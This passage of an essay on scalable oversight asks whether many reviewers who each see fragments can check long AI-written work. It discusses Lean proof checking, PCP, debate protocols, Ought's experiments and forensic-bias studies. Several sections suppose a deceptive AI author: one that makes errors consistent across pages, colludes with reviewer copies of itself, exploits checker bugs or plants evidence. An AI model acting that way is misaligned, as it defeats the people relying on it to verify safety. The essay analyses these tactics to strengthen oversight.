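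If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those within each room will be nearly equal after a few hours, but the whole building will take days to even out. During those days, one thermometer in each room is enough to predict what will happen. Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends on them only through an overall quantity, such as a room's average temperature.

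A nearly decomposable task is easy to divide and to summarize. Simon's example of a safe shows how much effort this can save. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar trying combinations at random would need 50 billion billion attempts on average. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time in about 500 attempts. Ten burglars could take one dial each and work without talking. Without the clicks, no one can check a dial on its own, because it gives no sign of being right until the other nine are right too.

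An overseer needs a way to tell whether a fragment is sound without relying on the other fragments. A table of chlorine readings allows this, since anyone can check the arithmetic, but the claim that the program is safe all year can't be checked on its own, and neither can the two-word pieces of Wei Dai's French sentence.

Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature and in human organizations, where people deal mostly with their own department. He noted an exception in the economy, where most industries depend closely on only a few others, but consumers are strongly linked to nearly all of them. A safety report could easily have a part like that, since every test relies on the chlorine sensor even though it might take up only one page.

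Even when most links between fragments are weak, they can add up because there are so many of them. If links within a fragment are much stronger, as in Simon's building, two pages of the waterworks report might be fifty times as likely to contradict each other when they are in the same fragment. But the report has only 400 pairs of pages within fragments, and 19,500 pairs across fragments. The reviewers would then have a chance to catch only about half of the contradictions, and the rest would be spread over thousands of pairs that no reviewer sees together.

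Simon wondered whether the world is as divisible as it looks. He suggested that if important systems exist that don't split neatly into parts, people may largely fail to notice or understand them. An overseer who is good at judging separable work might likewise find it hard to tell when work is not separable.

### Pieces that can act together

A designer who wants to deceive can create links between the parts as well as exploit existing ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, is trying to estimate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic by analysing its internal calculations instead of waiting for it to misbehave. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers, speaking for himself, described the aim as breaking a frightening object into pieces "that can't conspire against you".

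He gave an example of how not to do it. A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, and a single neuron can't be deceptively aligned, meaning that it can't pretend to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Checking the neurons one at a time and finding each of them harmless wouldn't show that the network is safe, because deception, like all thinking, "lives in how the components interact". Each piece has to be harmless by itself and also unable to combine with the others to produce a bad result.

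A review of the waterworks program could fail in the same way. Suppose a routine on page 40 doubles the chlorine dose whenever a maintenance flag is on, which makes sense for flushing pipes that nobody is drinking from. Another routine, on page 120, turns the flag on every time the clock resets. An honest and careful reviewer would pass either routine on its own, but the two together would poison the town's water after a power cut reset the clock.

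ARC's researcher suggests looking for pieces that are simple and independent. Many of the centre's methods add up terms that are uncorrelated, as far as anyone can tell. Independence limits the error in the total. If a hundred estimates are each wrong by 1, in random directions, their errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by about 10. If the errors all go in the same direction, the total is off by 100, even though each estimate is no worse. The centre doesn't yet have a complete method of this kind, and the researcher admits that it lacks even a clear definition of the analysis it wants.

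His argument is about the parts of a model, but it also applies to the parts of a report. Forty people may read the waterworks report separately, but one AI wrote all 200 pages and could have made the errors consistent with one another. If the reviewers are also AI models, they might coordinate too, especially if they are copies of the model that wrote the report. Copies could do this without exchanging messages, because they may all decide to overlook the same kind of fault.

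## When a small check can stand for the whole

Forty reviewers can each approve five pages of a report that contradicts itself, because the conflicting statements are in pages read by different reviewers. Mathematics and computer science have methods that let a *local check*, which reads only a small part of the work, help certify the whole, even when every part depends on the others. These methods require the author to write the work in a special form or defend it under special rules.

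### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than a year and a half to read at a line a second for eight hours a day. Versions in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Yet the day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

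They could do this because of how Lean proofs build on one another. Every theorem has an exact statement that includes the conditions under which it holds. A later proof can use the theorem only by citing it and proving that those conditions are met. For example, a theorem might state that no even number greater than 2 is prime. To apply it to some number n, the author has to prove that n is even and greater than 2. The program that checks this step needs the theorem's statement but not its proof, which it checks separately. Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, has nearly 300,000 theorems that authors can cite in this way (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

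If the safety claim on page 31 of the waterworks report were a Lean theorem, it would have to include the condition that the water is warm. Using it on page 164 to conclude that the program is safe all year would require a proof that the water is always warm. A reviewer of page 164 would notice if that proof were missing without turning to page 31, because the condition would be part of the theorem.

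These checks reduce how much people have to read, but the program still has to check every step, because one bad step could invalidate the whole proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depended on 1,484,729 separate definitions and results, and that the only axioms underlying them were Lean's three standard ones. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checking program, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes.

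The checks also guarded against a dishonest author. The communities exported the proof to a file that could not run any code, so that nothing malicious in the original could interfere with the check. A dishonest author might also exploit a bug in the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that people found several in Lean and its checkers that year. He therefore wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The communities used it alongside several others, written independently in different programming languages, which made them less likely to share a bug.

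### Somebody has to read the theorem

A program can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem stated in the file, but people still have to confirm that the stated theorem is the one they wanted.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard's version is false because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will pass every check.

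A proof can also be correct but prove less than readers expect. Buzzard found that about 38 of the 290 Lean files in OpenAI's October release did not even state the main theorem of the paper they came with. One file accompanies a claimed proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the file proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the files covered the main theorems, but a reader who knew only that a paper "came with a Lean proof" could easily have assumed they did.

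Just reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups.

The Riemann hypothesis was easier because its statement was already in Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, and experts had vetted it. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, also made with Claude. Its theorem statements were identical, so nobody had to work out again what it proved, and Rubinstein finished checking it by the next day.

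The Lean check had already shown that the theorem was true, but not why. Understanding the proof takes much longer. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide to the original, with help from several AI models. So far the guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims and doesn't fully prove any of them.

### Reading a few letters of a proof

A checker doesn't always have to read every step. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved the PCP theorem, named after *probabilistically checkable proofs*. It applies to every problem in the class NP, the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a reasonable time. One such problem is whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most a given length.

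By the theorem, an author can rewrite any such proof in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of letters at random positions, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correctly written proof of a true statement, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false one at least half the time.

Repeating the test with new random positions makes it as reliable as anyone wants. A false proof passes one test with probability at most 1/2, two tests with probability at most 1/4, and k tests with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. The chance of accepting it is below one in a thousand after ten tests and below one in a billion after thirty.

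If an ordinary proof has one wrong line in 17 million, a reader who checks a thousand lines at random has only a one in 17,000 chance of finding it. The rewriting therefore has to spread the effects of any error so widely that reading a few random letters will probably reveal it.

A simple code shows how this is possible. Suppose the waterworks report has one chapter on the tests and another that draws conclusions from them, and both depend on the answers to three questions. Did the tests cover winter? Was the sensor accurate? Did the backup pump work? In the chapter on tests, the answers are no, yes and yes, but the conclusions are based on yes to all three. For every group of questions, each chapter lists whether the number of yes answers in that group is odd or even.

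| Questions counted | Chapter on tests | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Even | Even |
| Winter | Even | Odd |
| Sensor | Odd | Odd |
| Pump | Odd | Odd |
| Winter and sensor | Odd | Even |
| Winter and pump | Odd | Even |
| Sensor and pump | Even | Even |
| All three | Even | Odd |

The chapters disagree about only one fact, but their tables differ in four rows out of eight. Whenever two chapters disagree about anything, exactly half the rows in their tables differ. If each chapter had twenty facts, a reviewer who compared just ten random rows of the two tables would miss a disagreement only once in 1,024 times.

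This protection has three requirements. First, the author has to use a redundant code. This one is extremely inefficient, since twenty facts need a table of 1,048,576 entries, but the PCP theorem uses more compact codes. Second, the author has to fix the tables before the questions arrive, because an AI that could make up each entry on request would give matching answers for both chapters. Third, the author must not be able to predict the questions, or it could make the checked rows agree and leave the others wrong.

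A dishonest author could also fill a table with entries that don't come from any set of answers, but local checks can catch this too. The entries for "winter and sensor" and "sensor and pump" determine the entry for "winter and pump", because the sensor counts twice and cancels out. A checker can test random combinations like this by reading three entries at a time. If at least a tenth of the entries would have to change for the table to match a set of answers, the table fails each test at least a tenth of the time.

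### When the facts come from people

All this assumes that the original claim is mathematical. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers work whose correctness depends on human judgment, such as a long legal contract. It treats the human judge as a "black box" that answers questions but whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Earlier researchers had proved that no general method can verify such work with only a few questions. If the result depends on a thousand human judgments all being right, a verifier has to check all thousand.

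Chen and colleagues show that spot checks can work if the result would survive a small share of wrong judgments. Suppose a conclusion holds as long as no more than 1 percent of the judgments behind it are wrong. If the conclusion is false, more than 1 percent must be wrong, and 300 random checks will find at least one wrong judgment about 95 percent of the time. The number of checks needed does not grow with the length of the contract.

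Their method also makes the AI commit to its answers at the start by sending a checksum, a short code calculated from all the answers. Without it, the AI could choose different answers to suit different questions. They suggest designers could make work less fragile by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

### A dispute about one pixel

Debate brings in a second AI to look for mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 and illustrated it with a game about a photograph. Two players can see the picture, but the judge can't. One says it shows a cat and the other says it shows a dog. They argue about smaller and smaller parts of it until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at. The pixel's colour can settle the argument because the players have already committed to what it should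 be, even though one pixel alone doesn't reveal whether the animal is a cat.

The logic is clearer when the players argue about a number. Suppose each pixel in a 1,024 by 1,024 picture is either black or white, and Alice overstates the number of black ones. She has to say how many are in each half, and her two figures must add up to her total. Since her total is too high, her figure for at least one half must be too high, and Bob picks a half where it is. After twenty such choices, they reach a single pixel that Alice has called black, and the judge sees that it is white.

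The same approach can work on less tidy disputes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, arguing about a large change to some software. Bob says one function gives a wrong result, and Alice defends the function by tracing through its steps. Bob disputes a step that uses a library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the documentation is for a different version. The judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the software.

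Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If Alice's final answer is wrong, there must be a first wrong step. That step's inputs are correct but its result doesn't follow from them, so the judge only has to look at the result and its two inputs. In a calculation of about a million yes-or-no steps, Bob's choice takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits. That allows about 8 million (2²³) possible inputs, few enough that the judge would count as a low-bandwidth overseer.

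But Bob has to find the first wrong step, and the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It doesn't guarantee that training will produce such debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns against concluding from results like this that people could supervise AI systems on equally hard problems, and argues that research on oversight should focus on learning.

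Chen and colleagues point out that debate also needs two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful and motivated to win. If Bob is a copy of Alice and chooses not to challenge her mistake, the judge will never look at the step that contains it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a worse problem, *obfuscated arguments*. An AI can make a bad argument whose flaw neither debater can find, even though both know there must be one.

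*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains the problem with an example about prime numbers. A computer can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If an odd number p is prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, 2¹⁴ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. So 15 isn't prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 3 and 5. More reliable tests work in a similar way on numbers hundreds of digits long. But no known method lets an ordinary computer quickly factor the product of two very large primes.

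Suppose Alice claims that such a product is prime. She sorts the possible factors into ten groups and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the test and knows she is wrong, but he doesn't know which group to challenge. The two factors are in at most two of the groups, so a random guess will be wrong at least 80 percent of the time. Alice then splits the group he chose into ten more, and they repeat this until they reach a single number. The judge tries dividing by it, finds that it isn't a factor, and declares Alice the winner.

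An honest critic of the waterworks report could be in the same position. It might have good evidence that the chlorine program is dangerous, such as a trial in which the dose was far too high, but not know which of the ten thousand steps in the safety argument was wrong. A judge who looks only at disputed steps would see one sound step after another and never consider the trial. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

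One solution is to make Alice write out the complete argument in steps that people can judge. But this gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the debaters can go straight to the disputed part and leave the rest unwritten.

### Betting on where the mistake is

In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then chooses which claim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns more the further off his probability is, but loses if she gets the direction wrong.

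Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on ten claims all being true, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. Alice can pick a claim that is probably true and object that 90 percent is too low, but Bob is off by only ten percentage points, so she gains little. If she hides another flaw in the same way in the next round, his error there is at most one percentage point.

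Suppose Alice is honest, all ten claims are true, and her conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob can give the same answer as before, and she can again show only small errors. The protocol can't distinguish a correct argument of this kind from a false one, so it rejects both to be safe.

Alice therefore has to find a *stable* argument, one that doesn't depend too much on any small set of claims. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If the conclusion needs all of ten claims, ρ is 10, because ten 1 percent risks can add up to 10 percent.

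A conclusion based on a majority can be much more stable. Suppose Alice says that 60 out of 90 studies support a drug. At least 15 of those 60, or one in four, must be wrong for the majority to disappear, so ρ is 4.

The method requires a lot of computation. The upper limit on Bob's work grows about eightfold with each extra claim Alice makes in a round, so she can make only a few at a time. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, not for each one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem. Three other researchers found and corrected the mistake, and they are now among the paper's authors.

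The same three, with Brown-Cohen, published a simpler method in October 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors. If the objection is correct, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one of her claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues with that claim.

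In the drug example, Bob could check ten of the 60 favourable studies. If 15 were wrong, he would miss all of them only about 4 percent of the time. If Alice had instead relied on 50 studies out of 99, one bad study would overturn her majority, and ten checks would miss it 80 percent of the time. Bob would therefore object to that argument. He could also object to Alice's argument about prime numbers, which fails if even one group contains a factor. He doesn't need to know where the flaw is to make either objection.

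The saving grows with each round. Suppose Alice divides every claim into 99 smaller ones five times over. Checking everything would mean judging about 9.5 billion claims. But if ρ is 4 at every level, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of catching a false conclusion. A little over 3,000 runs would catch it 95 percent of the time. Unlike the 2025 guarantee, this one applies to each individual question.

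Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it can consult human judgment only by asking questions. To improve on it, designers would have to know more about how people reach their judgments. The proof assumes that the person answers the final small question correctly.

### What an ordinary report lacks

The waterworks report would do badly under these rules. Its conclusion fails if the sensor was faulty, the calculations were wrong, or the tests left out winter. If forty chapters each have to be right, ρ is 40, and an AI defending the report could lose even if every chapter were right.

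Somebody could make the argument more stable by repeating the tests with different sensors in different seasons and relying on what most of them showed. That would change the work itself, because it requires buying more sensors and waiting for winter. No way of dividing the pages among reviewers could have the same effect.

Formal proof could help with part of the report. If engineers described the chlorine program in Lean and tried to prove that its dose never exceeds the legal limit, the proof would fail because two harmless-looking routines, on pages 40 and 120, together cause an overdose after a power cut. The time and labour needed for such work are falling quickly. Hales notes that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in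 11 days.

But the proof would cover the program only as the engineers had described it. It could not show that the sensor was accurate, that the operators would respond to an alarm, or that the engineers had thought of everything that might harm the town. The Riemann hypothesis has a precise statement, even though nobody has proved it. Nobody has a precise statement of "this waterworks is safe", and unless people can agree on one, a reviewer with five pages of ordinary prose has to rely on judgment.

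## Experiments with people who saw only part of the task

Experimenters can measure how well people work and judge from fragments. Most have asked whether people who each see only part of a task can do hard work together. Fewer have asked whether a judge is harder to mislead when someone hides part of the case from the judge. A group could easily do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

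### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay for programmers. A player worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen them. The puzzles came from the website Project Euler. One of the simpler ones is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, report that 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems and solved four. The volunteers spent only 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans thought that one person working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes for each. So even a team that lost no time in handovers would have left some problems unfinished. Ought (2018) added that some of the volunteers could not have solved these problems alone either, which makes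 it hard to say how many failures came from dividing the work.

The individual chains are more informative than the total. Three players, working in quick succession, solved a problem called Prize Strings. On another problem, the thirteenth attempt was still wrong, but only by about one part in a hundred million. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for a total of nearly seven hours and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that was still there when the last player finished. Feynman's operators could limit the effects of an error because they knew how their calculation fitted together, whereas a relay player had ten minutes to learn how the code fitted together and find the mistake.

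In a comment on Goldhaber and Evans's post, one player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The best turns came when an earlier player had left a small, separate job. On a problem about prime numbers, for instance, somebody had noted that the team needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for.

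Goldhaber and Evans made no careful comparison, so they concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person. The relay limited each player's time, but every player could open the whole document, so the players were closer to Saunders's high-bandwidth overseers than to clerks who see a few words each.

In Ought's other experiments of 2018, which used a program called Mosaic, each participant saw only one question and could either answer it or write subquestions for other people. Seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations met online for an hour at a time. In most of the seven sessions they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, with 90 seconds for each turn.

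Ought found that a question one person could answer in five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Dividing the work slowed it down, whereas the weather office had divided its charts to meet a deadline. The sessions lasted an hour, so the group finished few questions. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and described the method as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also concluded that the 90-second limit had made people frantic, and that a limit on text, such as 400 characters in and out, would be a better test.

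### Giving workers back the plot

Two studies of crowd work, in which people do small paid tasks online, looked for ways to restore the overall picture without anyone having to read everything.

In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) chose a task that seems impossible to do in fragments, rating how important each scene is to a story. One of their texts was *Hard Feelings*, a short mystery by Barbara D'Amato. Two police officers disagree about whether a man they left in a burning apartment was already dead. One thought he felt cold, but her partner thought he felt warm. It turns out that her hands were hot from feeling her way along a wall, and her partner's were cold from packing snow onto another man's burns. Someone who reads only the snow scene can't know that it explains the mystery.

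Verroios and Bernstein cut the story into 29 pieces. Workers read four pieces each and wrote a short summary. Other workers voted for the best summaries and combined them three at a time, until a single summary covered the whole plot. A second set of workers then read the overall summary, followed by the more detailed summaries that led down to their own few pieces, and rated those pieces. No piece could score higher than the section it belonged to, so an exciting scene in a minor subplot still got a low score.

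The snow scene ranked among the top five, as it did in the ratings of four experienced freelancers who had read everything. Those ratings were the standard for the experiment. In short lists of the story's most important scenes, the tree got about 50 percent more right than workers who had seen only four pieces and no summaries. For a 104-minute film, it got three to four times as many right. It did nearly as well as ordinary crowd workers who had read or watched the whole thing, though those workers did measurably better at picking the story's six most important scenes.

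When workers received only the overall summary before rating their scenes, they did about as well on the story as with the full tree, but much worse on the film, whose summary left out too many plot details. Simon described this same loss in outlines. Sending workers back through the intermediate summaries recovered some of the missing details.

It was also expensive.

| Who rated the scenes | Film | Story |
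|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who saw four scenes each | $60 | $22 |
| Crowd workers who saw everything | $80 | $40 |
| Context tree | $210 | $70 |
| Experienced freelancers who saw everything | $160 | $80 |

For the film, the tree cost more than hiring the freelancers whose opinion it was meant to match. The method makes sense only for material too long for one person, such as a television series of ten seasons, and Verroios and Bernstein didn't test it on anything like that. They did test it on an artificial puzzle of 462,400 words, in which sequences of related words formed letters and numbers, and sequences of those formed a picture of a tennis player. After the upward pass, most of the racket was missing. The racket became much clearer after workers who had seen the rough picture went back over the parts.

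In 2016, Nathan Hahn, Joseph Chang, Ji Eun Kim and Aniket Kittur presented the Knowledge Accelerator, which relied on a computer to manage the overall picture. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016) describes how crowd workers researched questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. A machine-learning program sorted what they found into topics, created new assignments and built the structure of the final article.

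The group produced articles on eleven questions, at about $100 each. Paid reviewers rated them significantly higher than comparison web pages, including the top five Google results. Travel was an exception, which Kittur attributed to the money spent on travel sites. These results are impressive for non-experts who each worked on a small part of a question. But the articles were compared with existing pages, not with the work of a single writer paid $100 to answer the same question. Advice about drains is also easy to divide, because a tip about a plunger is useful whatever someone else learns about drain cleaner. The scenes in D'Amato's story depend on one another much more.

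People who each see only part of a task can do some hard work together if something supplies the context they lack, such as a layer of summaries or a program that organizes the topics. In both studies, that extra layer did the aggregator's job and also guided what workers looked for. It could also mislead them. The person who summarized the snow scene could have hidden the solution just by leaving out the snow.

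### A judge with 650 characters

None of these workers had an opponent, but in 2019 Ought changed its experiments to include one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who has to decide what a music critic thought of an album but may read no more than 650 characters of the review, far less than the whole text. Two experts have read all of it. One gives an honest answer, and the other tries to trick the judge with a plausible wrong one. The judge can ask up to six questions before choosing. The experts can't lie about what the review says or where a quotation appears in it, so the judge can rely on those claims.

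Each question a judge asked received two answers, one honest and one malicious, and a different judge had to choose between them. That judge could ask questions too, and the process continued until a judge chose without asking any. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months and never reached a verdict. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agreed to follow only one branch of the argument, much as debaters narrow a dispute about an image to one pixel.

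The 650-character limit is about 110 words, nearly three times the maximum Saunders calculated for a low-bandwidth overseer. Even with that much text, Ought could not yet show that judges reliably picked the honest answer. Ought had expected players to discover good strategies by trying to win, but they mostly hadn't.

The next experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), was simpler. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built the best case for the claim using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut it. Separate judges looked at each step without seeing the other steps, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

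| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims with quotations, then the claim | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The last row offers only limited reassurance about deception. Only one false claim in 25 got through, but Ought chose the passing marks after seeing the data, to keep false approvals rare. Its rule rejected a claim if roughly the most sceptical judge of any step gave it less than a 23 percent chance of being valid. Under a less extreme rule, which Ought used to study the mistakes, nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. Rejecting every claim without reading anything would have been right about half the time. Ought called the performance "brittle" because judges disagreed so widely about the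 same step.

In eight of the nine false approvals, the judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. They also had trouble with quotations that meant something else in context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The expert defending it quoted phrases in which Ebert called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Ebert meant immature adults, and a reader of the whole review could tell, because he mentions, for example, that one of them is a college graduate. The honest expert knew this but couldn't show the judge, because the clues were scattered through the review and the rebuttal was limited to 200 characters.

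This experiment could measure how much accuracy judges lose by seeing only part of a review, but not whether their narrow view protects them from being misled. Ought defined the right answer as the opinion of an expert who had read the whole review, so judges with fragments could at best equal a full reader. Testing for protection would have required a second group of judges who read the entire review along with the same one-sided arguments. If some of them had been persuaded to abandon the right answer while the judges with fragments kept it, that would have been evidence for Christiano's idea.

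Ought ended this line of work at the end of 2019 and went on to build software for forecasters. Wei Dai, commenting on Evans's announcement of the results, said they did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened, since no further update had appeared.

### Fingerprints with a story attached

Forensic scientists have better evidence that hiding information can help. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print and decides whether the same finger made both. The decision should depend only on the ridges, but examiners often know a lot about the case too.

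In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror, with David Charlton and Ailsa Péron, tested five experienced fingerprint examiners on their own past work. Each received a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague described them as the prints from a well-known FBI error that had linked an innocent American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The examiners were supposed to ignore that and judge only the prints. Three now said that the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one stood by the original decision.

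Five people is a very small sample, and examiners sometimes change their minds without any prompting. In a larger study that Bradford Ulery and colleagues published in 2012, examiners who saw the same prints again after several months repeated about nine in ten of their identifications. If each of Dror's five examiners had a one in ten chance of changing their decision, the chance of four or more changing would be less than one in two thousand, so the story about Madrid almost certainly had an effect.

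A second study by Dror and Charlton, also from 2006, gave a weaker result. Six examiners each looked again at eight pairs from their old cases. For half of the pairs, they were also told something about the suspect, such as that he had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. They changed four of the 24 decisions they made with this information and two of the 24 they made without it. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Together, the two studies suggest that a dramatic story can overturn an expert's judgment and that routine information about a case does so much less often.

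Later research supports the general point. In 2019, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko reviewed experiments on working forensic analysts and found that information about the suspect or the crime influenced conclusions in nine of the eleven studies that tested for this.

In a rape case in the US state of Georgia, DNA analysts who knew that one of the accused men had testified against the others concluded that they could not exclude a particular suspect from a mixed sample. Dror and Greg Hampikian later gave the same data to seventeen analysts who knew nothing about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed with the original conclusion. Knowing about the testimony may not explain all of the difference, because the disagreement among the seventeen shows that the sample was hard to interpret even without that knowledge.

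### Choosing what to hide, and for how long

A fingerprint examiner needs the suspect's print, but one who sees a clear print too early may be tempted to find the same features in a smudged one. In 2008 Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a procedure called *sequential unmasking* to address this problem in DNA work. The analyst first studies the sample from the crime scene and writes down what it could show. The analyst then sees the profiles of people whose DNA ought to be there, such as the victim, and sees the suspect's profile last. Dror and others extended the idea to fingerprints and similar comparisons in 2015. Their version lets examiners revise their first analysis after seeing the suspect's print, but requires them to record the change so that a later reader can see how the print affected the analysis.

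Unlike a permanently narrow view, this procedure eventually gives the examiner all the relevant information, but only after the examiner has made a first judgment without it. A town could do something similar with its waterworks report. Each reviewer would get the description of the tests and write down what the tests could and could not establish. Only then would the reviewer see the AI's conclusion that the program is safe all year, a step the forty reviewers in the original scheme never reach. A reviewer who had already written "summer only" would be well placed to object.

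Somebody still has to decide what counts as relevant, which is much less clear in some cases than in others. In 2015 the US National Commission on Forensic Science advised that examiners should rely only on information relevant to their task. For a fingerprint examiner, that includes the surface a print came from, because a curved bottle can distort the print. It excludes a confession, which contains no information about the ridges. An examiner who takes a confession into account may be right more often, because a confession is good evidence of guilt. But the court will then count the confession twice, once by itself and once as part of a match that looks independent. The aggregator of a safety report can also count the same evidence twice when separate findings share a source.

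The argument has been fiercest among forensic pathologists, who have to decide whether a death was a homicide or an accident, for example, as well as what injury caused it. In 2021 Dror and colleagues published an experiment in which 133 of them considered the death of a small child. All of them received the same medical findings, but some read that the child was Black and had been in the care of the mother's boyfriend, and others that the child was white and had been with a grandmother. The first group was more likely to call the death a homicide. Many medical examiners objected that who was looking after a child is relevant to such an investigation. They also pointed out that the experiment had changed race and caretaker together, so nobody could tell which had made the difference. Hiding who the caretaker was would remove a source of bias if that fact is irrelevant, but otherwise it would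 make pathologists less accurate.

Ought's judges lacked the parts of the review that would have corrected a misleading quotation, while the fingerprint examiners were given a story that should not have affected their decision. Both results support hiding information that is irrelevant to a judgment and showing what is relevant. Neither group of researchers found a way to separate the two without someone who understood the whole case. Forensic laboratories can give that job to a case manager, who reads the file and decides what the examiner sees and when.

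Almost none of this research involved an opponent who could adapt. Dror wrote his false stories in advance and didn't adjust them to each examiner's doubts. Ought's malicious experts came closest, and the judges with narrow views did not reliably win against them. Sequential unmasking also assumes that the print is genuine. It keeps a detective's theory away from the examiner, but it wouldn't protect against a detective who had planted the print. The AI in the waterworks example could plant evidence in the same way, because it wrote every page that its reviewers would unmask.

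## Tests with language models, and reports from systems in use

Experiments with people stay small because people work slowly and must be paid, but researchers can have language models repeat a tiny task millions of times. In 2025 a team at the company Cognizant did this to divide a task more finely than any calculating office had.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so twenty disks need at least 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, language models working alone could usually manage five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

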